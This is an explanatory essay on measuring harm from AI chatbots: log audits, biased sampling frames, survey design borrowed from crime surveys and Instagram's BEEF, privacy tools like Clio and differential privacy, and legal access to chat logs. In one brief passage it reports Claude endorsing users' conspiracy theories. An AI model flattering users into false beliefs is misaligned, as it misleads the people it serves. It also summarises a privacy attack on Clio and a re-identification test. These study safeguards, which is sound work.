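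OpenAI supplied both the production rates and the judge, a version of GPT-5, and outsiders cannot recalculate the rates. Using the same judge on the public chats and the production data can by itself make their rates agree. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers everywhere, a failure that never occurred would have a measured rate of 0.1% in both datasets, and the prediction would look perfect. The test is therefore good evidence that old public chats can roughly reproduce OpenAI's own count of ordinary conversational failures. Checking whether that count is correct would require human labels.

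The production rates have a coverage gap too, because they come from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are much rarer than in Codex. They also cover only one company, OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, but had no production data from the other three developers to check the result. They acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

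### Donated chats, shared links and paid panels

WildChat's users had to consent twice to publication before they started typing, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes. Some disclosed sensitive information anyway, but others presumably took their most private questions to another service. The later release, WildChat-4.8M, has another gap for anyone counting harm, because its standard version omits 1.54 million conversations classed as toxic, about a third of the full collection.

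*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through links on five services. Because users decide after a conversation whether to share it, they can pick only those that seem useful, funny or alarming. The sample could therefore overstate spectacular failures and miss private or dull ones. The mix of products also depends on who shares links. Of the 129,584 conversations in the release that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined, 94,086 came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. Another collection of shared links, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 conversations by September 2026. It keeps toxic output and is more current than WildChat because it grows every week, but it too contains only what people chose to publish.

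In data donation, people give researchers their own transcripts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 donated transcripts from the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, whose conversations outsiders have few other ways to study. The donors chose what to share. The researchers then removed short transcripts and role-play that had no connection to the user's real identity, which left 145. They kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. A study of role-play that goes wrong would have needed many of the discarded transcripts.

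Paid panels can reduce this picking and choosing by collecting long histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans whom a data company, Measure Protocol, recruited and paid. The histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Rutgers University has a panel of 73,852 people, and its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Both panels are opt-in, so neither is a random sample of users, whatever its size. People who will let a researcher read their chats may be less troubled, or less worried about privacy, than people who won't.

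| Frame | How a conversation gets in | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The company stores it and its analysts don't exclude it | Business traffic, deleted chats, other companies' products |
| WildChat | The user accepts publication in return for free access | Private matters, agentic work, recent use |
| Shared links | The user publishes it afterwards | Embarrassing or unremarkable conversations |
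| Donated transcripts | The user selects it and hands it over | Whatever the donor prefers to hide |
| Paid panels | A panel member shares a history for money | People who refuse to join, chats deleted before collection |

These biases don't all push in the same direction, so two frames that agree are better evidence than one frame of twice the size.

### What the AI Observatory found in the discarded half

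Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, lead the AI Observatory, which pools several of these sources. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people, 52 models and seven existing datasets. Reuel and Longpre's paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, tests how the filter that Anthropic uses to study AI at work would change this collection. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the filter would remove 48% of the conversations, and sensitive subjects are more common among the conversations it would remove.

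| Subject | Share of the removed conversations | Share in Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

If the last column describes the conversations that the filter keeps, harassment and hate appear in about 16% of the whole collection (0.48 × 27.5% + 0.52 × 5.66%). The filter would reduce that share to under 6% and discard more than four-fifths of the conversations that contain them.

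The 48% is a share of the Observatory's conversations, not of Claude's traffic, where work may be much more common. Anthropic was also not trying to count harm. It told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions, and a report on the economy can reasonably leave out a conversation about a quarrel with a boyfriend. But such a report doesn't describe all use. Academic studies can mislead in the same way. *Beyond the Final Prompt* excluded self-harm, explicit sexual content, dangerous wrongdoing, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests. This is sensible for a study of how context affects answers, but it would make the sample useless for measuring harm.

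The Observatory has the same gaps as its seven sources, which include WildChat and collections of shared links. Guo notes that people may hesitate to donate sensitive chats, so even its higher figures could be too low. Anthropic says that public datasets lean towards casual use. Both criticisms can be right because they concern different sampling frames.

### When the missing tenth is five times as harmful

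Suppose that an audit finds harm in 0.1% of the conversations in its frame. The frame omits one group that accounts for 10% of all use, and the rate in that group is five times as high, at 0.5%. The true rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%

The published rate of 0.1% is about 29% lower than the true rate of 0.14%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%, which includes the true rate. A sample of 1.5 million would narrow the interval to about 0.095% to 0.105%, well below the true rate.

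More generally, if the missing share of use is *m* and its harm rate is *k* times the rate in the frame, then

true rate = published rate × (1 + *m* × (*k* − 1))

If the missing conversations were harmful at the same rate as the rest, *k* would be 1 and the published rate would be correct. If none of them were harmful, the published rate would be about 11% too high. If an auditor knows only that 10% of conversations are missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.09%, if none of the missing conversations are harmful, to 10.09%, if all of them are.

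A small sample from the missing group would improve the estimate far more than another million conversations from the frame. Reviewers who read 5,000 of the group's conversations would find about 25 harmful ones, a rate of 0.5%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Because the group accounts for only a tenth of all use, this adds only 0.02 points of uncertainty to the combined estimate, which becomes 0.14%, with an interval of about 0.12% to 0.16%.

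## Asking people what happened to them

A population survey can reach people who are missing from a developer's logs, and an interviewer can ask what happened after the chat ended, whether the person told anybody, and if not, why. But the answers depend on memory. Designers of victimization surveys have spent fifty years finding out how badly people remember what happened to them and what helps them remember.

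### How crime surveys help people remember

If an interviewer asks only whether someone has been the victim of a crime, many people will leave out a shove from a relative or a theft by a friend because they don't think of these as crimes. Interviewers for the American survey, the NCVS, therefore start by asking about specific events, such as whether anyone attacked or threatened the person with a knife, by throwing something or by grabbing them. They also mention places where it might have happened and people who might have done it. If the person says yes, the interviewer asks a second, longer set of questions about what happened, when, and whether the police found out. The survey's staff use those answers to decide whether the incident counts as a crime and how to classify it.

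The choice of prompts greatly affects how much crime a survey records. The new American questionnaire recorded 23% more violent crime in 2024 than the old one.

People also misdate events. Someone may remember a burglary from nine months ago as having happened within the past six. Survey researchers call this telescoping, and it inflates the count. NCVS interviewers return to each household every six months, up to seven times, so they can check whether the household has already described an incident. The first interview has no earlier one to check against, so for decades the survey left first-interview results out of its published estimates. It now includes them with an adjustment.

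Surveys need a rule for counting repeated victimization. A person whose partner hits them every week can't describe each assault, but may be able to estimate the number. In a typical year each NCVS respondent represents roughly 1,200 people, so one respondent who reports 200 assaults would add about 240,000 to the national total. The survey limits this by counting at most ten incidents in such a series. The Crime Survey for England and Wales used a limit of five until 2019, when it adopted higher limits that depend on the type of crime. A low limit makes the trend steadier but hides much of the violence that the worst-affected victims suffer. A survey about AI assistants would need a similar rule for someone who has had distressing conversations every night for a month.

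In the private section of the English and Welsh survey, respondents enter their answers on the interviewer's device, so nobody else in the room hears them. The estimated share of people who suffered domestic abuse in the past year rose from 7.8% to 9.6% in the year to March 2026. Part of the increase came from changes the Office for National Statistics had made to the questionnaire, so the two figures don't show how much abuse itself rose, if it rose at all. Giving the old questions to a random half of the sample, as the Americans did, makes it possible to separate the effect of the new questions from any change in abuse.

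The survey's response rate was 48%. Statisticians can weight the answers to match the population's age, sex and region, but people with a violent partner may be less able to take part than others of the same age in the same town, and weighting can't correct for that.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In 2021 Instagram ran a survey of this kind, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), on a random sample of its users. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook who had returned as a consultant, worked on it. The results are in an internal slide deck, Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports that the survey received 270,000 responses.

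The survey covered 22 issues, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. Most of the questions were concrete, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, had happened longer ago, or had not happened. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, which Bejar annotated, includes a guide to TRIPS, the older Meta survey that BEEF took these answer options from. According to the guide, the middle option is meant to reduce over-reporting, because people who can only say yes or no about the last week may say yes about something older. This is an easy way to reduce telescoping, though a second interview works better.

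Anyone who reported a recent experience then answered further questions about one issue, including how often it had happened, who was responsible, how they felt and what they did about it.

In the past seven days, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues. The 22 issues include seeing too many ads and having the app crash, as well as bullying and self-harm, so this figure doesn't measure harm. The share of users who had any of the 22 experiences must be higher, since each person answered for only five. But in October 2021 Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the last week.

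The results for 13- to 15-year-olds attracted the most attention. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, first reports the share who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week as 24.4%, then as 13% after the company's researchers revised the figure. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article, also gives revised figures.

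| Experience in the past seven days, ages 13 to 15 | First figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | More than 20% |

The figures differ because, according to Bejar's notes, the first ones were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers in the survey. According to the slide deck, 54.1% of that age group had reported at least one. Multiplying 24.4% by 54.1% gives 13.2%, and multiplying 39.4% by 54.1% gives 21.3%, so the wrong denominator accounts for almost the whole revision. The higher number still appeared after the correction. KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports Bejar citing "more than 25%" for unwanted advances and gives the 13% further down.

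The 13% figure has weaknesses too. Age was the last question, so Instagram knew it for only the 67.5% of respondents who finished. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the Journal that the survey was worldwide and had not precisely defined an unwanted advance. One teenager might have counted a clumsy compliment that another would have ignored. Even if half of the 13% had reported only something that mild, about one young teenager in fifteen would have received something worse in a week.

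The follow-up questions produced information that a review of public posts could not. People who had received unwanted advances said that 68.6% of the advances came by direct message and 93.8% came from strangers. Across all the issues, the most common response was to block or mute the account, and the next most common was to close Instagram. Talking to a parent or close friend was one of the least common.

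### From bad experience to removed post

Bejar told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had a bad experience, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of those who reported it had the content taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed. The reporting rate for serious harm is probably higher than 1%, because the 510,000 include people who were merely annoyed by ads or crashes. But the rate for unwanted advances may have been low because there was no suitable way to report them. Bejar testified that, as of September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing an unwanted sexual advance.

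He had seen better forms raise completion rates. During his first period at Facebook, only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the steps for reporting bullying and harassment. After his team rewrote the questions in language it tested with teenagers, and covered more kinds of problem, 82% did.

Meta's public reports instead measured prevalence, defined as the share of views that went to content that broke its rules. Bejar argued that this missed most of what upset people. He testified that at Facebook before 2015, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the rules, and half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders. In Facebook's work with Yale researchers, for example, a 16-year-old boy had flagged as bullying a post that read "I got contacts. No more glasses." The post might have been a joke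 at his expense, or he might have pressed the wrong button, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

The gap between the two measures can look larger than it is. Social Media Today describes a complaint by 33 states that contrasts Meta's published rate for hate speech, 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views, with the 19.3% of Instagram users who told the TRIPS survey that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. One is a share of views and the other a share of people. If 10 in 10,000 views contain hate speech and a user sees 210 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

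1 − 0.999²¹⁰ ≈ 19%

Hate speech isn't spread evenly, and many users see far more than 210 posts, so the match is partly luck. But both numbers could be right even if Meta and its users agreed completely on what hate speech is. Bejar's evidence that most reports fall outside the rules is a much better argument that they disagree.

Stone told the Journal that it was "absurd" to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and that Meta acted on both. *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress* (Ortutay, 2023) quotes a statement in which Meta said such surveys had led to features like warnings on hurtful comments. Meta had stopped running BEEF by then, but said it still ran many other surveys of users' perceptions. Bejar repeated his criticism in August 2026 at a trial in California, where a coalition of state attorneys general accuses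 Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use by young people. Meta denies wrongdoing (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*).

### Opinions, habits and harm

Surveys about AI assistants have mostly asked about opinions and use. In a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans aged 13 to 28, 41% said that AI made them anxious, but some may have been thinking about their job prospects, and people can be anxious about AI without having been harmed by it. Pew's 2026 survey of American teenagers found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Neither result would change if chatbots began giving much worse advice, at least until people noticed.

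Common Sense Media came closer in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or characters. About a third of the teenagers who had used one said that something it said or did had made them uncomfortable. The question was about an experience but covered no fixed period, so the answers can't be turned into a yearly rate. Anything from an odd remark to a sexual approach to a 13-year-old could also count as uncomfortable.

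Three screening questions that follow the crime surveys' methods might read:

1. Since 1 September, have you started, stopped or changed a medicine, or put off seeing a doctor, because of something an AI chatbot told you?
2. Since 1 September, have you lost money, or had to pay to put something right, after following a chatbot's advice or letting an AI tool do a task for you?
3. Since 1 September, has a conversation with a chatbot left you so upset or frightened that you couldn't sleep, work, study or look after someone?

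Each question would have the same three answers as BEEF, with "Yes, but before 1 September" in the middle. None of the questions uses the word "harm", because people would have to decide for themselves what counts as harm. The first question is about a risky action, and only a follow-up can establish how it affected the person's health. Someone who stopped taking a medicine may have become ill, felt no different, or been right to stop. Further questions would cover when it happened, how many times, which assistant was involved, whom the person told and, if they told nobody, why not.

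The exact words of a question need testing on the people who will answer it. Facebook and Yale held focus groups and interviews with young teenagers and found that they associated "report" with authority and getting into trouble. The 13- and 14-year-olds preferred "This post is a problem". People may also understand a question differently even when it is translated well. High-school students in Indonesia told the researchers that bullying was entertaining and that they did it to each other all the time, so a yes to a question about bullying may mean something different there.

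People who don't use assistants would need a different question, perhaps whether anyone had used AI to write messages or make images that threatened or humiliated them. Many victims couldn't answer it, because people can't usually tell from a threatening message whether the sender used AI to write it.

### When mistaken answers outnumber true ones

Suppose an assistant seriously harmed 0.1% of people in the past three months, and researchers survey 10,000 people about it, ten of whom were harmed. If all ten say yes, and 1% of the other 9,990 say yes by mistake, the survey records about 110 cases. Its estimate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 91% of the people who say yes are wrong.

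Missed cases matter much less than false alarms, as with a classifier in a log audit. Even if all ten real victims forgot or kept quiet, the count would fall only from 110 to 100.

The survey would also be almost useless for measuring progress. If the developer halved the harm, the count would fall from 110 to 105, a change much smaller than the sampling error. If slightly more people also misread the question the next time and 1.2% wrongly said yes, the count would rise to about 125 even though the harm had halved.

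An error rate of 1% or more is realistic. People click the wrong box, misunderstand the question, remember an older event or answer without reading. Some give false answers on purpose. The Pew Research Center has described a test in which 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in online poll claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Surveys that recruit people at random by address get far fewer false answers, but even a small error rate can distort the estimate for a harm that affects 0.1% of people.

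The same problem is central to a long dispute over how often Americans use guns in self-defence. In 1995 the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz published a telephone survey of about 5,000 American adults, of whom about 1.3% said they had done so in the past year. That would mean about 2.5 million uses a year nationwide, whereas the NCVS implied a figure nearer 100,000. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued that most of the larger estimate could come from a small share of people mistakenly answering yes. The NCVS is less prone to this error because it asks about self-defence only after a person has described a crime. Kleck objected that people hide their gun use from government interviewers. He may be partly right, since an opening question that is too strict misses real cases, but closing the gap would take more than twenty hidden cases for every admitted one.

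A second stage of questions is also the best remedy for surveys about AI. Suppose that interviewers ask all 110 people for details and rule out 95 of the 100 mistaken cases, because the event happened last year, or the person had only read about it, or no chatbot was involved. The estimate falls to 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, which is still 50% higher than the true rate but much closer to it than 1.1%. Interviewers can also ask about something impossible, such as problems with an assistant that doesn't exist, to estimate how many people say yes whatever the question.

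The problem is much smaller for common experiences. If 1% of the teenagers who had received no unwanted advances on Instagram had mistakenly said they had, the true rate would be about 12% instead of the reported 13%.

### Harm that people don't notice

Follow-up questions can't reveal harm to people who don't know anything went wrong, such as the Claude users who went on believing the conspiracy theories it had endorsed. Interviews are also no better than complaints for establishing causes. Someone who left their partner after weeks of asking a chatbot about the relationship may blame the chatbot, thank it, or think it made no difference, and the interviewer has no way to check whether they're right.

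Instagram's survey partly avoided the need for users to work out what had caused their experiences, by comparing two groups. The company had kept a random group of users, known as a holdout, from receiving recent changes by some of its teams, and it asked both them and ordinary users many of the BEEF questions. Users with the changes were less likely to say they had seen disturbing violent images or had trouble posting, but more likely to have concerns about how Instagram used their data.

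An AI developer could do the same when it updates a model. It could ask users of the old and new versions, without mentioning the chatbot, how they had slept, whether they had seen friends, or whether they had stopped a treatment. The comparison would show only how the two versions differ, though, so it would miss harm that both cause.

A survey would also need a huge sample to measure a rare harm. Instagram designed its survey to detect a difference of one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of people harmed from 0.1% to 0.05%, a developer would need about 47,000 people in each group, even if everyone answered correctly. If 1% of unharmed people mistakenly said they had been harmed, it would need nearly 700,000 in each.

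### Linking answers to conversations

If people agree, researchers can also check their answers against what they typed. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 users and compared their answers with their conversations, which software classified without anyone reading them. Emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, who were also more likely to say that they considered ChatGPT a friend. A log audit alone could have found the emotional language, but the researchers needed the survey to learn how those users regarded ChatGPT.

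The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was an experiment. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't randomize the time spent, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people better or worse off.

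Consent limits who can take part in such studies. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. Those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the service heavily and confided in it a lot. But only 244 of the 1,131, or about 22%, agreed to donate their chats.

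## Privacy and access to conversations

Zhang and colleagues asked users for permission to read their chats, but log auditors usually don't ask. People who complain decide what to disclose and to whom, and survey respondents can refuse the interview or skip a question. Someone whose conversation is in an auditor's random sample has typically only accepted the developer's terms of service, and may never learn of the audit.

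A sample gives a trustworthy rate only if a conversation's content doesn't affect its chance of being selected in some unknown way. But the conversations that matter most for measuring harm, such as those about suicide, illness or a violent partner, are often the ones people least want strangers to read. Some people will refuse if auditors ask permission, and they may differ from those who agree. Auditors who don't ask are reading private conversations without specific consent. Unless nearly everyone agrees, auditors can't combine a random sample with individual consent and full transcripts.

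An opt-in sample solves the consent problem but brings back the self-selection that makes complaints unreliable. Suppose 0.1% of users have had a harmful conversation, and 22% of unharmed users agree to share their chats but only 11% of harmed users do. The auditors would find harm among 0.05% of the people who agree, half the true rate. They couldn't correct the error because they would know nothing about the people who refused.

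### How Clio works

Anthropic gives up the full transcripts instead. Its research tool Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, has AI models read the conversations and shows people only the patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
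2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
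6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

When Anthropic ran Clio on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final descriptions. Private information included anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. The test checked descriptions of clusters, not of single conversations, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each cluster held at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 clusters, and finding no leaks in 100 clusters rules out only a leak rate above about 3%.

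When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then read flagged conversations. The safety staff used this process to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam.

For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the clusters it planned to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

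*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio containing synthetic medical chats. The attack showed that all of Clio's layers of protection could fail together and reveal private details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring better filters, but considers such an attack on the live system far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that more filters will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

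### Planting secrets to find leaks

Checking summaries for leaks is hard without knowing which secrets the conversations contain. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026), a test released in January 2026, therefore uses conversations with planted secrets. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a "canary", such as a made-up email address, phone number or unusual phrase. Software then clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. A canary counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in a summary.

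Mehta compared these summaries with a version that published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and automatically blanked out text that looked like an email address, phone number, postal code or canary.

| | No protection | Both protections |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters containing canaries | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters that leaked a canary | 50 | 0 |
| Canaries in published clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
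| Canaries that leaked | 51 | 0 |

Mehta deliberately chose a method that copies users' words, and most of the conversations it could copy from contained a canary, so the 50 leaks in 52 clusters (96%) are not an estimate of how often real systems leak. Clio should leak much less often because it instructs its models to describe clusters without private details.

The zero also overstates how well the protections work. The redaction rules targeted the kinds of text that Mehta had planted, and the test ignored paraphrases. A summary that mentioned the only midwife in a named village would have passed. Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but redaction probably prevented most of the leaks, since the 32 published clusters still contained 93% of the canaries.

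The minimum cluster size removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%) but only about 7% of the canaries, so the lost clusters were mostly tiny. Losing them would hardly matter in a study of general chatbot use, but they may be the important ones in a study of rare harms.

### Letting people read less, or read under supervision

Software can also redact conversations before anyone reads them. Reviewers can then follow the whole exchange and correct a classifier's mistakes, which they can't do from a cluster summary. But a job, a town and a diagnosis may together identify someone even after the software removes the name. Redaction can remove evidence too. A reviewer judging whether an assistant helped a stalker needs to know whether it supplied the victim's real address.

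Auditors can classify only the assistant's replies, as the Microsoft detectors do, which limits how much sensitive user text people have to label. Labelers still see some of it, because assistants often repeat what users tell them.

Another solution is the secure research room used by statistical agencies. The US Census Bureau and the Office for National Statistics let approved researchers analyse confidential records on controlled systems, and staff check the results before releasing them. If AI developers did the same, outside reviewers could read actual conversations without being able to take copies away. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers saw only aggregates. Users would still have to trust the reviewers, because they would see the private material.

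### Why noise can hide ten cases

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google system for summarising chatbot use, apply it to conversations. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that differ by a single conversation. A procedure *M* that adds random noise before publishing is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

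Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *E*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including or excluding one conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Someone who sees the published count therefore learns very little about whether it includes a particular conversation. A looser version of the definition adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side.

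An auditor can protect a simple count by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. The noise is usually near zero but occasionally large, and the chance that it exceeds *t* in either direction is about e^(−ε*t*). At ε = 0.1, the published count will be within about 30 of the true count about 95% of the time.

An error of 30 is negligible in a national total of 100,000 cases (0.03%), but for a small group with ten cases, the published figure could be anything from −20 to 40. If the true number doubled to 20, the published figure could easily fall. Raising ε to 1 would shrink the noise to about 3 in either direction, but the presence of one conversation could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

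Each further question about the same conversations uses up more of the privacy budget, because the ε values add up. An auditor who wants to publish ten counts with a total ε of 0.1 can give each an ε of 0.01, which raises the noise to about 300 either way. Counts for separate groups don't have this problem as long as each conversation belongs to only one group. Publishing less often also helps. Ten cases a week make 520 a year, and if the auditor publishes only the yearly total, noise of 30 either way is tolerable.

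The noise in these calculations is enough to protect a single conversation, but not all of one person's conversations. If one user could contribute up to 50 harmful conversations, protecting that user equally well would require 50 times as much noise, or about 1,500 either way. Liu and colleagues' system also protects single conversations, and they describe protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

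In their tests, detail disappeared quickly as they strengthened the privacy setting. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and a score for how many topics survived fell from 0.723 to 0.078. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of at least 4. With an ε of 4, one conversation could make a result about 55 times as likely.

Google has since used Urania at a much lower ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling helps keep ε low, because an outsider can't tell whether a given conversation was in the sample. The team dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and found that the noise ruled out precise comparisons of the wording of prompts. The method could show that people make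 logos and football pictures, but it would be a poor way to look for injuries to as few as ten users.

One advantage of differential privacy over dropping small clusters is that auditors know how much noise they added and can include it in the margin of error. But it protects only what they publish, and doesn't stop an employee or a hacker from reading the original logs.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

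The most serious drawback of keeping conversations private is probably that people can't check how they are classified. Auditors need human labels to measure a classifier's errors, and people can't label conversations they aren't allowed to read. Anthropic says this made errors in its pilot hard to catch. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude answered them about its own users' chats.

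If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in conversations where nothing went wrong, so Anthropic advises them to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic also warns that clusters can't support strong claims about how common harms are, and recommends classifying conversations into fixed categories instead. In its original tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. That is a small error in a study of popular topics, but it is thirty times the rate of a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations.

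Minimum cluster sizes can hide a rare harm. In a sample of about 250,000 conversations, as in Anthropic's pilot, a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times. A minimum of 50 would remove it or merge it into a broader cluster.

Some harms, such as growing dependence on the assistant, develop over many conversations. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify people by combining results but also prevents researchers from tracking anyone over time. It says it would reassess the privacy risks if it ever supported such tracking.

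Removing identifiers also prevents auditors from asking users what happened after the chat, because they no longer know whom to contact.

### Would people stop asking for help?

Weaker privacy could itself do harm if people stopped confiding in chatbots. Mehta argues that publishing narrow summaries, even without names, could deter people from asking about suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or their immigration status. Tamkin and colleagues also worry that users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust. Neither measured whether this happens.

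Some evidence from other kinds of monitoring suggests that people may avoid sensitive subjects when they think they are being watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in June 2013. But people may fear an intelligence agency much more than a safety audit. An experiment could test the effect of an audit directly by telling a random group of users about it and comparing how often they raise sensitive subjects with how often an uninformed group does.

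Deterrence would also distort the audit. If 1,000 people a week tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts and a news story about monitoring makes 100 of them stop, the auditors will record a 10% fall in such conversations. The developer might take credit for an improvement even though just as many people are suicidal and fewer are asking for help.

Outside companies, as well as auditors, may see what people type to chatbots. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, entered "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one other company, and three sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use websites. Private modes greatly reduced the sharing. A developer that sends data to advertisers has a weak case for refusing a well-protected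 audit on privacy grounds, though users may still mind a human reader more than a tracker they have never heard of.

### Survey answers and chat logs in court

American crime survey respondents have legal protection that chatbot users lack. Federal law makes identifiable answers to the National Crime Victimization Survey immune from legal process, and nobody can use them as evidence in any proceeding without the respondent's consent. A respondent can therefore describe an assault by a partner without fearing that a lawyer will obtain the interview. Protection is weaker in England and Wales, where disclosing personal information that the Office for National Statistics holds is a crime, but with exceptions for court orders and criminal investigations.

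No comparable law covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, as a copyright case in New York has shown. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted chat logs as evidence of how ChatGPT uses their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* of November 2025 required OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case.

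Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. This would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers could not have checked whether OpenAI's search had missed anything.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, he reasoned that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI and so had weaker privacy interests than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded. He relied on three safeguards: the removal of identifying information, a protective order that limits who can see the logs, and the reduced size of the sample. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). But people who tell a chatbot something to get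 an answer are sharing it for a narrower purpose than people who complain to a regulator, and few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

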